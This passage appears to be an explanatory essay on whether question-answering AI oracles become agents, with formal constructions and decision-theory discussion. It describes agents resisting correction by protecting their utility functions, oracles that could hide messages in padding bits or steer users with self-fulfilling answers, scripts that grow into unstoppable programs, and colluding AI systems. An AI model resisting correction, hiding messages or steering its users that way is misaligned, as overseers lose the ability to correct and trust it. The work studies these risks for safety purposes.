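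A later exchange produced a more useful test, which is whether a system's outputs would change if people were going to respond to them differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One reader of the forum post about the paper argued that the system becomes an agent as soon as anybody acts on its advice. Another replied that a powerful agent's outputs are dangerous because they bring about a certain outcome even when people try to prevent it. To do that, the agent has to adjust its outputs to how people will respond. An oracle's outputs depend only on what is true, so when its users respond differently, the outputs stay the same and the outcome changes.

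A value oracle is not an agent by this test. In counterfactual mugging, it returns 45 for paying and 0 for refusing. An agent that follows the highest value pays and one that follows the lowest refuses, but the oracle gives both the same numbers. The oracle and the loop together do aim at an outcome, so the claim about assembly is true of the combination, but it doesn't follow that the oracle was already an agent.

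In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people will add the loop anyway. An agent can always restrict itself to giving reports, so it does at least as well as a tool, and better whenever acting helps. It is also faster because it doesn't wait for human approval. If approval takes up half the time that a trading program needs for each decision, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. Gwern's main argument is that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on. This argument doesn't apply to a perfect value oracle, since no further data or calculation could improve its answers. The argument about speed still applies, because a person's approval takes time even if the oracle answers instantly.

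### Spelling out a program

The claim about specification rests on four premises.

1. Programs can express policies.
2. Some of these programs are agents.
3. The oracle's answers are enough to pick out a program with high expected utility.
4. Somebody or something runs that program.

The first premise is true whenever there are finitely many histories, since a program can then contain the whole policy as a table. The premise also needs a convention for programs that run forever without choosing an action, such as counting them as doing nothing. With infinitely many histories, there are more policies than programs, so most policies cannot be written as programs.

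On the second premise, *Ideal agent*, a short note on how to define agents, describes an agent as a representation of its values, a model of the world, and planning. A program can contain all three. If the utility function takes 100 bits, a description of the environment 500, and an instruction to try every policy and follow the best one 200, the whole agent takes 800 bits.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the oracle. An existence oracle is enough if it accepts the first bits of a program in place of the first actions of a policy. The method below is standard in computer science, though no published work seems to apply it to utility queries. Suppose that all values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the computer detects where a program ends and ignores any later bits, so padding a shorter program to exactly 1,000 bits doesn't change what it does. The agent then proceeds as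 follows.

1. Find the highest value to ten binary places by repeated halving, which takes ten questions. The result is a number t that some program reaches and that no program beats by more than 1/1,024.
2. Ask whether any program that begins with 0 reaches t. If the answer is yes, write down 0. If it is no, write down 1.
3. Do the same for each later bit, keeping the bits already written, until there are 1,000.

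At every stage, at least one program that begins with the bits written so far reaches t. After the last bit, only one such program remains, so it reaches t. The procedure takes 1,010 questions and finds a program whose value is within 1/1,024 of the best.

Programs of three bits show how it works.

| Program | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

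Some program reaches ½ and some program reaches ¾, but none reaches ⅞, so after three questions the agent sets t = ¾. No program that begins with 0 reaches ¾, so the first bit is 1. Some program that begins with 10 reaches ¾, so the second bit is 0. The program 100 does not reach ¾, so the last bit is 1 and the agent has found 101.

A value oracle evaluates one program at a time, so finding the best program may take too many queries. Suppose the computer reads any program that starts with a certain ten bits as a table of actions, stored in the other 990 bits. There are 2⁹⁹⁰ such tables, and the environment may reward only one of them. By the needle-in-a-haystack argument, the agent would then need at least 5 × 10²⁹⁷ queries on average. Querying every program would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ queries, or about 10³⁰¹.

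Eliezer Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to make a similar point against Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Anyone can calculate what a given sequence of moves does and how long it is, but finding the shortest solution is hard. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. Yudkowsky concluded that a general-purpose planning program would have to settle for good answers instead of the best ones. Its answer would depend on its shortcuts as well as its utility function.

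An existence oracle would make the Rubik's Cube easy to solve. There are 18 possible moves, since each of the six faces can turn in three ways. If the oracle can tell whether a given opening leads to a solution within k moves, five questions are enough to find the length of the shortest solution. Finding each move then takes at most 17 more, so a solution of up to 20 moves takes at most 345 questions. Without the oracle, there are about 10²⁵ sequences of 20 moves to try.

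### How powerful the oracle has to be

The oracle therefore has to answer questions about whole sets of programs, but an ordinary computer may be able to answer them too. If every program has a time limit and the environment is an ordinary program with finitely many histories, a computer could answer each question by trying all the programs, so the existence oracle only saves time. If a computer can also calculate the value of any one program quickly, the questions belong to the class *NP*, which contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a yes answer once it has the right evidence. Here the evidence is a program whose value reaches t. An oracle for NP problems would then be enough to construct the program.

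More power is necessary if the programs have no time limit, or if the environment contains other users of the oracle.

| Programs and environment | What is enough to answer the questions |
|---|---|
| Programs with a time limit, in an environment without oracles | An ordinary computer, given enough time |
| Programs without a time limit, in an environment without oracles | A halting oracle |
| Programs with a time limit, in an environment with other oracle users | A reflective oracle |

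With a reflective oracle, the agent can leave out the number t. At each bit, it asks the oracle whether the best program that continues with 0 is better than the best one that continues with 1. If the two are equally good, the agent can use either bit.

### Who runs the program

Only the fourth premise involves anything happening in the world. An oracle that has no goals and only answers questions can't run the program it has specified, and critics of the idea that oracles are dangerous often take their argument no further.

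*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a forum essay, told largely as a story, about the limits of this reassurance. In the story, a user asks a language model that has no goals and makes no long-term plans for a better way to get many paperclips by tomorrow. The model replies with a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The essay counts the script as an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model wasn't trying to create an agent. It produced the script because it had learned to give good answers, and the script was a good answer. In the main version of the story, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. In the other version, the user runs it, and it grows into a mass of cooperating programs that nobody can stop.

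The same is true of the construction with 1,010 questions. Each yes-or-no answer depends only on the values of programs. If the program with the highest value is an agent, the bits will encode that agent, even though no question or answer mentioned an agent.

A reader raised the same issue in the exchange about the Scientist AI, imagining someone who asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installs it. The reader wondered whether an oracle trained only to tell the truth could push the world towards an outcome when used this way. The construction shows that it could, because the user searches for the program with the highest expected utility and then runs it. The oracle itself still isn't an agent by the test in that exchange, but the program may be one. The program's expected utility depends on how people in the environment would respond, so if some program can get its result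 despite their interference, the search will tend to find it. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a malicious user could turn their system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continually telling it what happened next.

A critic commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* complained that it presents an intuition as an argument. The critic read the essay as claiming that a system's agency is independent of its power to optimise, and called this false on any reasonable definition of the two. They are separate in the construction, where the agent finishes all 1,010 questions before anything acts, but only because the oracle has every value in advance. A system that has to learn about its environment by acting in it can't finish optimising first, so the critic may well be right about real systems. The construction also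 doesn't support the essay's stronger claim that agents will always be the most accessible means of doing great harm, because that depends on which programs have the highest values.

### Planners and lookup tables

The best program might be a table of actions that does no planning. Whether such a table counts as an agent depends on the definition. *Unsuccessful agents*, another note on defining agents, treats an agent as a kind of structure, so a program that maximises utility is still an agent in an environment where it can't achieve anything. On this view the table isn't an agent, because it has no model of the world and nothing to plan with. According to the note, however, much of the literature defines agents only by their behaviour, so some researchers would find the idea of an unsuccessful agent contradictory. Under a behavioural definition, a table that acts as well as a planner is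 as much an agent as the planner is. The oracle can't distinguish the two if they follow the same policy, since V(π) is then the same for both.

A limit on length makes tables less likely to win. With two actions and two observations at each step, a full table needs one bit for every history.

| Actions taken (n) | Bits in the table | Fits within 1,000 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Yes |
| 9 | 511 | Yes |
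| 10 | 1,023 | No |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | No |

Up to n = 9, there is always a table that does as well as any other program. At n = 20, a 1,000-bit program has to work out most of its actions from something much shorter than a table, but this could still be a simple rule, such as "always pay", which involves no planning. A planner uses the bits well when the environment is varied but has a short description. With no time limit, the 800-bit agent described earlier tries every policy and follows the best one, so no table or rule can beat it, though a simple rule might tie.

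A limit on running time has the opposite effect, because at n = 20 the planner would have to go through 2^1,048,575 policies before its first action. With strict limits on both length and time, the best program would probably combine some stored answers and simple rules with a little planning, and it might be hard to say whether it was an agent.

A user who wants an agent can write the 200 bits of planning code first and let the oracle's answers determine the other 800, since the existence oracle accepts any beginning. This takes 810 questions and gives the best program that starts with that planner. The other 800 bits could still make the planning pointless, for example by describing a world in which only one policy is possible. To exclude such cases, the user would have to define what it means for a program to make real use of its planner, and then ask only about programs that meet the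 definition.

### Agents inside the oracle

In the idealised model, the oracle is only a function from questions to answers, so nothing happens inside it. The claim about simulation therefore concerns any system that calculates or approximates the answers in place of a true oracle.

Such a calculation could involve a great many agents. Suppose a computer checks whether any 1,000-bit program reaches t by running each one in a simulated environment. About 7 × 10²⁴⁰ (2⁸⁰⁰) of these programs begin with the 200 bits of planning code, so the computer runs that many planners to answer a single question. The program that Leike and colleagues use to approximate a reflective oracle also runs the machines on its list, including any agents among them, for more and more steps.

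A proof can establish what a program will do without simulating it, as in Slepnev's model. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can model agents, such as people, scientifically without being an agent itself. A reader doubted that this offers much protection, because a system that learns to predict agents over long periods also learns how agents achieve their goals. The reader added that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might be able to apply the same pattern to itself. Gwern expects an intelligent tool to contain planners, which may discover dangerous strategies while they plan how to plan.

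Tallinn was more worried about side effects. He asked what an oracle would do with a very hard question, such as whether a given program halts, and what would stop it from taking over the planet's resources to calculate the answer. Karnofsky replied that his program would only apply a fixed procedure to fixed data on the hardware it already had. He thought Tallinn's question was reasonable for people who already suspected their oracle was unsafe.

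If the oracle's answers are exact, a simulated agent has very little influence. It can affect V(π) only through what it would do in the world that the question describes, which is already part of the correct answer. Any further effect would make the answer wrong. An approximate oracle makes this possible, because its users can't tell a deliberate error from an ordinary one.

### Policies that build agents

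An oracle could recommend delegating to another agent even if nobody asks it about programs. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers a tool that lists the best plans for achieving a goal with all the resources available. One of these resources is the tool itself, so he expects plans such as "create an AI with these motivations" to rank highest. He adds that other plans will score highly because they bring people back to the tool for more advice, even if the tool has no preferences.

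For an example with utility queries, suppose that each of an agent's first 1,000 actions types a 0 or a 1 into a computer, which then runs what was typed, and that the agent observes nothing in the meantime. A policy is then a 1,000-bit program, and V(π) is the expected utility of running it. If the agent searches for the best policy one action at a time, it asks the oracle exactly the same questions as in the bit-by-bit construction. Following the policy it finds also starts the program, so nobody else has to decide to run it. Whether such a policy is better than acting directly depends on the problem.

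### The oracle's room to steer

If every question has exactly one correct answer, an oracle that is always correct has no choice about what to say. A value oracle with a fixed prior has only one correct answer to each question, as long as its answers don't affect the world they describe. Other oracles may have several correct answers to a question, and could influence their users by choosing among them without ever being wrong.

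A naming oracle can choose between programs when there are ties. Suppose that the best program takes 500 of the 1,000 available bits and the rest are padding. Then 2⁵⁰⁰ versions of the program have the same value, and the oracle may return any of them, so it could put any message of up to 500 bits in the padding. The bit-by-bit construction doesn't allow this, because it always leads to the first program in numerical order that reaches t. In the example with three bits, 101 and 110 are equally good, but the answers always lead to 101 because the user asks about 0 before 1.

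An oracle can also have room to choose its answer when that answer affects the outcome it predicts. Bengio and colleagues mention election predictions that influence the result. If an oracle announces that a candidate will win with probability p, and voters react to the announcement, the prediction is correct only if the candidate's chance of winning after the announcement is p.

| Candidate's chance after the announcement | Correct predictions |
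|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.1p | 0.444 |
| 0.2 if p is below ½, otherwise 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 0.8 if p is below ½, otherwise 0.2 | None |

In the second row, the oracle can make the candidate the favourite or the outsider, and its prediction is accurate either way. With 20 separate elections of this kind, it would have more than a million correct sets of predictions to choose from. Reflective oracles for the same machines can also differ in this way. The third row has the same structure as the program W, for which no definite answer was correct.

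Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky includes a grimmer case, which he took from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease and is told that death is near and unavoidable. The patient believes this and gives up on life, so the prediction comes true at no cost. A rule that rewards only accurate predictions allows this answer. Yudkowsky points out that rewarding good outcomes instead would favour false statements whenever believing them had good effects.

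Armstrong worries that a tool might keep revising its list of plans to account for how people would react to the list, until it reached the only stable one, a single plan too attractive to refuse. In the comments on *Tools versus agents*, readers distinguished scoring a plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out from scoring it by what would happen if the tool displayed it. Only the second method rewards a plan for being persuasive. V(π) is the first kind of score, because it is the expected utility of following π, not of hearing about it.

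Bengio and colleagues would ask their system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. This removes the choice between self-fulfilling answers, but the remaining answer may be wrong about the real world. In the second row of the table, suppose the candidate's chance would be 0.6 if the oracle said nothing, and that announcing 0.6 raises it to 0.8. Gwern notes a similar problem with Google Maps and Waze, whose directions are followed by so many drivers that they change the traffic. One reader of the post about the Scientist AI thought that questions about imagined worlds would stop working if AI systems colluded.

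Bengio and colleagues rely on a training method whose objective has a single best solution, which a system approaches as its computing power grows. The same reader also objected that several models of the world might fit all the data yet give different answers to questions the data don't settle, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could choose among them without people being able to tell. In the oracle model, the prior prevents this. If two environments fit the observations equally well and are equally likely under the prior, and a policy is worth 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, a value oracle has to return 0.5. An oracle that could choose which environment to answer from could return 0.9 or 0.1, and its users' observations so far wouldn't contradict either answer.

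## How constructed agents and rival oracle users change the choice of policy

An agent that can build a successor, meaning a second agent that will act in its place, can use the oracle to decide whether to do so. Building the successor is an action like any other, so a policy that includes it has an expected utility. In a fair problem, it is never worth giving up utility to build a successor that can do only what the agent could do itself.

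### Paying for a replacement

Suppose that building a successor lowers utility by c, and that the successor would make the same observations and have the same available actions as the agent. Let π be a policy under which the agent first builds a successor, which then follows the policy σ.

1. The agent could follow σ itself without building anything.
2. The problem is fair, so σ earns the same whoever follows it. Building therefore lowers the expected utility by exactly c, and V(π) = V(σ) − c.
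3. The policy σ is one of the agent's own policies, so V(σ) is at most V(π*), where π* is the best policy.
4. It follows that V(π) ≤ V(π*) − c.

If the agent builds only after certain histories, with total probability q, the expected loss is qc instead of c. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars, so spending a dollar before the toss on a machine that will pay is worth 44 dollars.

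*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves a similar theorem about agents that can modify themselves. It pairs each self-modifying action with an imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron and then behave as the rewired robot would. Replacing every modification with its imitation gives a policy with the same outward behaviour and no modifications. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so an agent that runs UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

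When building is free, the agent may be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't determine what it will do. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that, at every step, chooses an action and the name of the policy that will make the next choice. (Some policies can't have names, because a policy's outputs include names, and there are always more such functions than names.) They prove that if the first policy maximises expected utility, every policy the agent later switches to does equally well on the histories that occur. A later policy may still contain bad instructions for histories that the agent never reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, and concluded that it never modifies itself.

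The proof by Everitt and colleagues requires the agent, when it calculates expected utility, to account for how a modification would change its later actions and to judge the results by its present utility function. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The program will make the change and stop trying to win if it scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then, but if it uses its present function, it will leave that function alone because it predicts that the change would lead to fewer wins. A program that ignores the effect of modifications on its later actions is indifferent between keeping its policy and damaging its own circuits. V(π) meets both requirements because it includes the consequences of building a successor and scores them with the original U.

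An agent that protects its utility function in this way also resists correction if the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may modify itself to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. Agents that explore by Thompson sampling could therefore prefer successors that don't.

### When building pays

The first step of the proof fails if the successor can do something the agent can't. Suppose the agent can consult its oracle only at the start, and learns of a policy with expected utility 10 that takes 1,023 bits to write down. If the agent has 500 bits of memory and the best policy that fits has expected utility 7, it does better by building a successor with enough memory for the first policy, as long as building it lowers expected utility by less than 3. A faster successor can also be worth building when the agent has to work out its actions under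 a time limit.

A successor may also work alongside the agent instead of replacing it. Suppose each body adds 5 to the total utility and building each extra body subtracts 3. Two bodies then yield 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 5 for one. With k bodies the total is 5k − 3(k − 1) = 2k + 3, so each further body adds 2. If nothing limits the number of bodies, there is no best policy, and the builder is in the same position as Eve with her apple.

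The second step fails if the world treats the builder and the successor differently. Suppose a bank lends only to programs whose code it can read. An agent that can't publish its own code might write a successor with public code that follows the same policy of repaying. If the loan is worth 4 and the successor costs 1, the agent gains 3. An unfair world can also favour agents that stay the same. Demski and colleagues point out that any theorem of this kind needs a fairness assumption, because a world could punish agents for not modifying themselves. They would count a penalty for walking east as fair, since an agent can walk another way, but not a penalty for being written in C++ instead of Python.

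The proof also assumes that the agent will carry out the policy it chooses. An agent that updates on its observations won't pay in counterfactual mugging once it has seen tails, so before the toss its expected winnings are zero. It would therefore pay up to 45 dollars to create a successor that does pay after tails, even though the successor has no new abilities and the problem is fair.

Such an agent may not reach a good decision theory by building successors. In retro blackmail, for example, a causal agent has no incentive to modify itself to refuse to pay. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal agents would not arrive at a satisfactory decision procedure by modifying themselves, and that evidential agents have a similar problem.

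### Approving of a successor one can't predict

UDT 1.1 chooses the response to every observation in one calculation, so the agent has no later decisions to trust. Demski and colleagues find their first theorem unsatisfying for this reason. They adopt Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's principle that a theory of trust between agents should cover an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. The agent should be able to approve of the successor from general facts about how the successor makes decisions.

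This is difficult for an agent that relies on proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that such an agent must accept in advance that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" also proves the statement itself. A system that proved this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can't certify even its own reasoning, so it can't certify a successor that reasons in the same system. One way to avoid this problem is to restrict which parts of its code the agent may rewrite.

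Demski and colleagues use probabilities instead, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They return to UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time and so leaves its later choices open. Such an agent sometimes has good reason to modify itself. In one of their examples, it presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again after learning that it is on the second try. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose that on the first try the agent thinks it will press red on the second with probability 0.8. Pressing red is then worth 4 dollars and pressing green 2. The agent would pay up to 6 dollars to force its later self to press green, because it could then be sure of getting 10.

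Their second theorem rules out cases like this by assumption. It requires that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's individual actions also looks at least as good to the agent. Under that condition, UDT 1.0 doesn't prefer to modify itself, but Demski and colleagues admit that the condition comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

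The third theorem further explains that trust. It assumes the agent knows that its later self will take the action with the highest expected utility, but not which action that is. It also assumes that each modification can change the response to only one observation and cannot force further modifications. Modifying the later response is then worth the same as already having that response. The agent therefore can't gain by forcing a response, since its later self will choose the best one anyway.

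This theorem also assumes that the agent's estimate of the later choice's value is at least as high as the true value of the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and they say it almost violates the principle they set out to respect. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the assumption for agents that learn, requiring only that the error disappear on average over time.

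The assumption is easier to accept for an agent with an existence oracle, because the oracle can find the highest value that any policy reaches before the agent has found a policy that reaches it. But an oracle can also make trust too easy. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* raises the concern that if an agent can use a reflective oracle to foresee the result of any computation, a theorem about its successors is little help in understanding how to trust a successor it can't foresee.

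Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* no longer treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are certain, and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *What comes with cheap math*, Demski describes newer work with Anson Berns on when one learning system can trust another. Claude, an AI model, produced much of the mathematics and checked it with the proof verifier Lean, but Demski had not yet vetted all the results himself. In the mathematical model, the learning systems take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and updatelessness is left out, so the results don't yet bear on the agent with a value oracle.

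### Asking again after an observation

The agent, or a successor with access to the oracle, could query the oracle again after making an observation. If the oracle uses the original prior, V(π) hasn't changed, so the same policy is still best. If it uses probabilities updated on the observation, its answers may change. In counterfactual mugging, after the coin has landed tails, an oracle that uses the prior still returns 45 for paying and 0 for refusing, while one that uses updated probabilities returns −10 and 0. Whoever builds the successor has to decide in advance which oracle it will consult. Before the toss, a successor has an expected value of 45 dollars if its oracle uses the prior and 0 if its oracle updates.

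Asking again under the prior can still fail when policies tie. In Dai's game of the two copies, suppose each copy asks an existence oracle, only after seeing its number, whether some policy worth 10 dollars answers A on that number. The answer is yes for 1, because of the policy AB, and for 2, because of BA, so both copies answer A and get nothing. They avoid this if each works out the whole policy in the same order. After choosing A for 1, each copy learns that no policy worth 10 dollars also answers A on 2, so it chooses B for 2.

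In many problems it makes no difference which probabilities the oracle uses. For any observation h that has probability P(h) if the agent follows π, the value of the policy splits into two parts:

V(π) = P(h) × V(π | h) + (1 − P(h)) × V(π | not h)

If the instructions for h and everything after it affect only V(π | h), the instructions that maximise this term also maximise the total, so the agent can safely update, as in the urn problem. In counterfactual mugging, however, the instruction for tails also affects what the agent receives on heads, which is part of V(π | not h). In XOR blackmail, the instruction for the letter affects P(h), the chance that the letter arrives.

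Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then once more for the usual bet. In one version, Omega rewards the agent on heads if the agent would have paid after seeing the same demonstration. The agent should then learn from the demonstration and pay only if the chance of tails is below 10/11. After k tails in n tosses, the chance of another tail is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After eight tails in a row, this chance is 9/10 and paying gains 1 dollar on average, but after ten in a row it is 11/12 and paying loses 83 cents on average.

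In the other version, Omega gives the reward with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. An instruction to pay after ten tails therefore also raises the chance of a reward after other demonstrations. The chance of seeing ten tails is 1/11, so on average the instruction gains 1/11 × ½ × 100 = 4.55 dollars and costs 1/11 × 11/12 × 10 = 0.83 dollars, and the agent should pay. Thus an agent that follows the best policy under the prior acts as if it had updated on the demonstration when Omega's prediction takes the demonstration into account, and otherwise ignores it.

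### One question or two

Some philosophers see no conflict when the two kinds of query disagree. On their view, a query under updated beliefs finds the best action now, a query under the prior finds the best policy, and an agent can accept both answers. Wyeth's division between action theories and policy theories fits this view. The philosopher William MacAskill takes a similar position in his critique of functional decision theory, and Daniel Herrmann does too, according to Demski's account of conversations with him.

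In 2026 Demski argued against this reconciliation. He thinks a decision theory should help in designing agents, and that a design should be judged by how well it performs when someone puts it into the problem. In counterfactual mugging, an updating procedure averages 0 dollars and an updateless one averages 45. Both face the same test, so the updating procedure's worse result can't be excused by saying that it answers a different question.

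An opponent could reject two premises of this argument. The first is that average performance over the whole problem is the right measure. Someone who cares only about the choice after tails may reply that averaging already favours the policy question. The second is that observation calibration, which Demski relies on, is the right standard for deciding which problems are fair tests. It allows a predictor to imagine the agent seeing something that never happens, and an opponent could insist on subjective-state calibration instead. Demski also concedes that no single updateless procedure is best in every problem, because each has to supply its own prior.

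Demski's second argument starts from what makes something an agent. An agent's many decisions serve common purposes, much as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Good advice shouldn't set one of those decisions against another. An agent that updates breaks this rule when it would pay before the toss to stop itself from refusing afterwards.

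Demski suggests testing for such conflicts by asking whether another procedure would be better from the standpoint of one decision without being worse from any other. This test doesn't settle counterfactual mugging, because paying is better as judged before the toss and refusing is better as judged after tails. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse if it values utility only in the world where it actually lives. For such an agent, uncertainty about how the coin would land was part of its uncertainty about what it values. His second argument therefore gives a reason to pay only to an agent that cares equally about both outcomes of the toss.

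Readers of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a forum post by Martín Soto, discussed a related defence of updating. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them, so it never makes a plan that it will abandon. It knows from the start that it will refuse to pay after tails. One reader answered that such a chooser would still rather turn itself into an agent that pays, if it could. Philosophers call a decision theory *self-recommending* if the theory permits choosing itself over other decision theories, and sophisticated choice seems to fail this test. Whether the failure matters is still disputed. Another reader thought that Soto begged the question against theories that need commitments by defining a stable theory as one that never needs them.

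### Chicken between two oracle users

An agent that uses the prior to choose its policy benefits from influencing whoever predicts it, but its rivals may be trying to do the same. In one version of the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either dares or swerves. Each gets 0 if both dare and 2 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1.

*Open-minded updatelessness* analyses a version in which the rival moves first, but knows the agent's policy and chooses the move that is best against it. The agent sees the move and then makes its own. With the payoffs above, its four policies have these values:

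| If the rival dares | If the rival swerves | Rival's best move | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | Swerve | 3 |
| Dare | Swerve | Swerve | 2 |
| Swerve | Dare | Dare | 1 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Dare | 1 |

An updating agent follows the third policy, since it makes the best reply to each move. The rival exploits this by daring. The first policy is best because the rival knows it would get 0 from daring and 1 from swerving. If the rival responds as predicted, the agent never has to carry out its instruction to crash.

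Suppose that both drivers have value oracles and that each describes the other to its oracle as a rival that responds to its policy. Each oracle returns 3 for always daring, so both drivers dare and get 0. The oracles calculate correctly from the descriptions they receive, but each driver fixes its policy assuming the other will adapt, and neither does.

With a shared reflective oracle, both descriptions would have to be consistent with what the drivers do, and their choices would form a Nash equilibrium. In one equilibrium only the first driver dares, and in another only the second does. In a third, each dares with probability ½, so they crash a quarter of the time and each gets 1.5 on average.

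### Commitment races

A driver who throws out the steering wheel first can no longer swerve, which forces the other driver to. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit early. *Open-minded updatelessness* quotes an earlier post that calls this the *commitment races* problem, in which agents want to commit as soon as possible so that others will adapt to them, and may therefore commit before they have thought enough. In the oracle model an answer takes no time, so a driver comes first if the other driver's policy depends on its own, not if it commits earlier.

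Soto argues that commitment races remain a problem for updateless agents. These agents already follow the policy they would have committed to, but which policy looks best depends on their prior. Suppose a driver gives probability p to a stubborn rival that always dares, and 1 − p to one that responds. Always daring is then worth 3(1 − p), while swerving whenever the rival dares is worth 1 against either rival, so daring is better if p is below 2/3. Two drivers who both set p at ½ will both dare, each expecting 1.5, and both get 0.

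If one driver sets p at ½ and the other at 0.8, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. An agent that knows this may be reluctant to let evidence of a rival's stubbornness affect its choice, because the rival could produce that evidence on purpose. Even thinking about the rival can reveal what it is likely to do. According to Demski, two updateless agents may race to make the least informed decision.

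Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and still react in whatever way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that calling agents "scared" to learn was a simplification. He thinks the issue is whether the agent should let its *action* depend on what it learns. If its action depends on the rival's move, it can avoid a crash with a stubborn rival, but a responsive rival can exploit it. Soto knows of no rule for deciding when to allow this that works whatever the agent believes. Learning everything and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because a rival can exploit that decision too if it depends on what the agent has learned.

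Another reader tried to work through the problem using a "HawkBot", a program that always dares. If a rival would swerve against a HawkBot, an agent should become one. But the agent shouldn't swerve against a HawkBot itself, or its rivals will become HawkBots. Refusing to swerve makes the agent a HawkBot too, and two HawkBots crash. By this reasoning, neither swerving nor daring can be right.

Soto also disagrees with Yudkowsky's view, as Soto reports it, that superintelligent agents would find a way to coordinate. He replies that this task gets harder as the players improve, like beating a copy of oneself at Go. Better players can find better methods of cooperation, but also better ways to take a larger share. Soto has seen no convincing argument that capable agents would solve the problem, though he doesn't claim that it is insoluble.

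One reader proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging. In the version that replaces the coin with a digit of the square root of 2, it refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit. The reader accepted that loss. Soto doubted that calculations and observations are clearly separate, and thought that some agents would still gain by committing before they had done certain calculations.

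### Reopening a commitment

A prior may also leave out a possibility. A driver might never have thought of a stubborn rival, so its prior includes only responsive ones. It chooses always to dare, which it expects to be worth 3. Then the rival dares, and the driver first considers that a rival might be stubborn. A value oracle could not have revealed this possibility earlier, because it calculates V(π) from the driver's prior.

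*Open-minded updatelessness* calls an agent *closed-minded* if it keeps to its original policy in such a case. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have held at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the best policy under this revised prior that is consistent with its past actions. An open-minded driver therefore asks how common stubborn rivals should have seemed before the game began. Under ordinary updating, the driver would instead raise the probability of a stubborn rival because it had just seen its rival dare.

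Suppose the driver decides that this figure should have been 0.8.

| Policy | Against a responsive rival (chance 0.2) | Against a stubborn rival (chance 0.8) | V(π) under the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare anyway | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Swerve if the rival dares | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The open-minded driver swerves, which is the better policy under the revised prior. But a responsive rival that foresees this will dare in order to make the driver consider stubborn rivals, and the driver then gets 1 instead of 3. A variant of the proposal avoids this by refusing to revise the policy whenever revision would make the agent exploitable in this way. Here the variant keeps daring, which is worth only 0.6 under the driver's revised prior. No agent can always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also be safe from exploitation. *Open-minded updatelessness* argues for following that policy,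 because the variant gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

The proposal doesn't include a rule for choosing the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, so two types of rival that were equally likely before a third came to mind stay equally likely. Critics object that the new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. Being closed-minded is also a problem, because a newly discovered rule of the game might forbid the action that the original policy requires.

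Soto thinks that open-minded updatelessness doesn't remove the basic trade-off and only explores which partial commitments look good given what we know now. A defender replied that the theory can itself recommend committing if an agent knows of a specific danger in staying open-minded, and that if the agent knows of none, assuming that open-mindedness will do harm seems arbitrary.

*Open-minded updatelessness* lists three reasons an open-minded agent might want a closed-minded successor: a fixed policy may take less computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs that it doesn't now endorse, and others may treat the two kinds of agent differently. For example, a rival in Chicken might find a closed-minded driver easier to simulate, which would make the driver's threat to dare more credible. Chicken would then no longer be a fair problem, and an open-minded driver could gain by paying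 for a closed-minded successor, even one with no new abilities.

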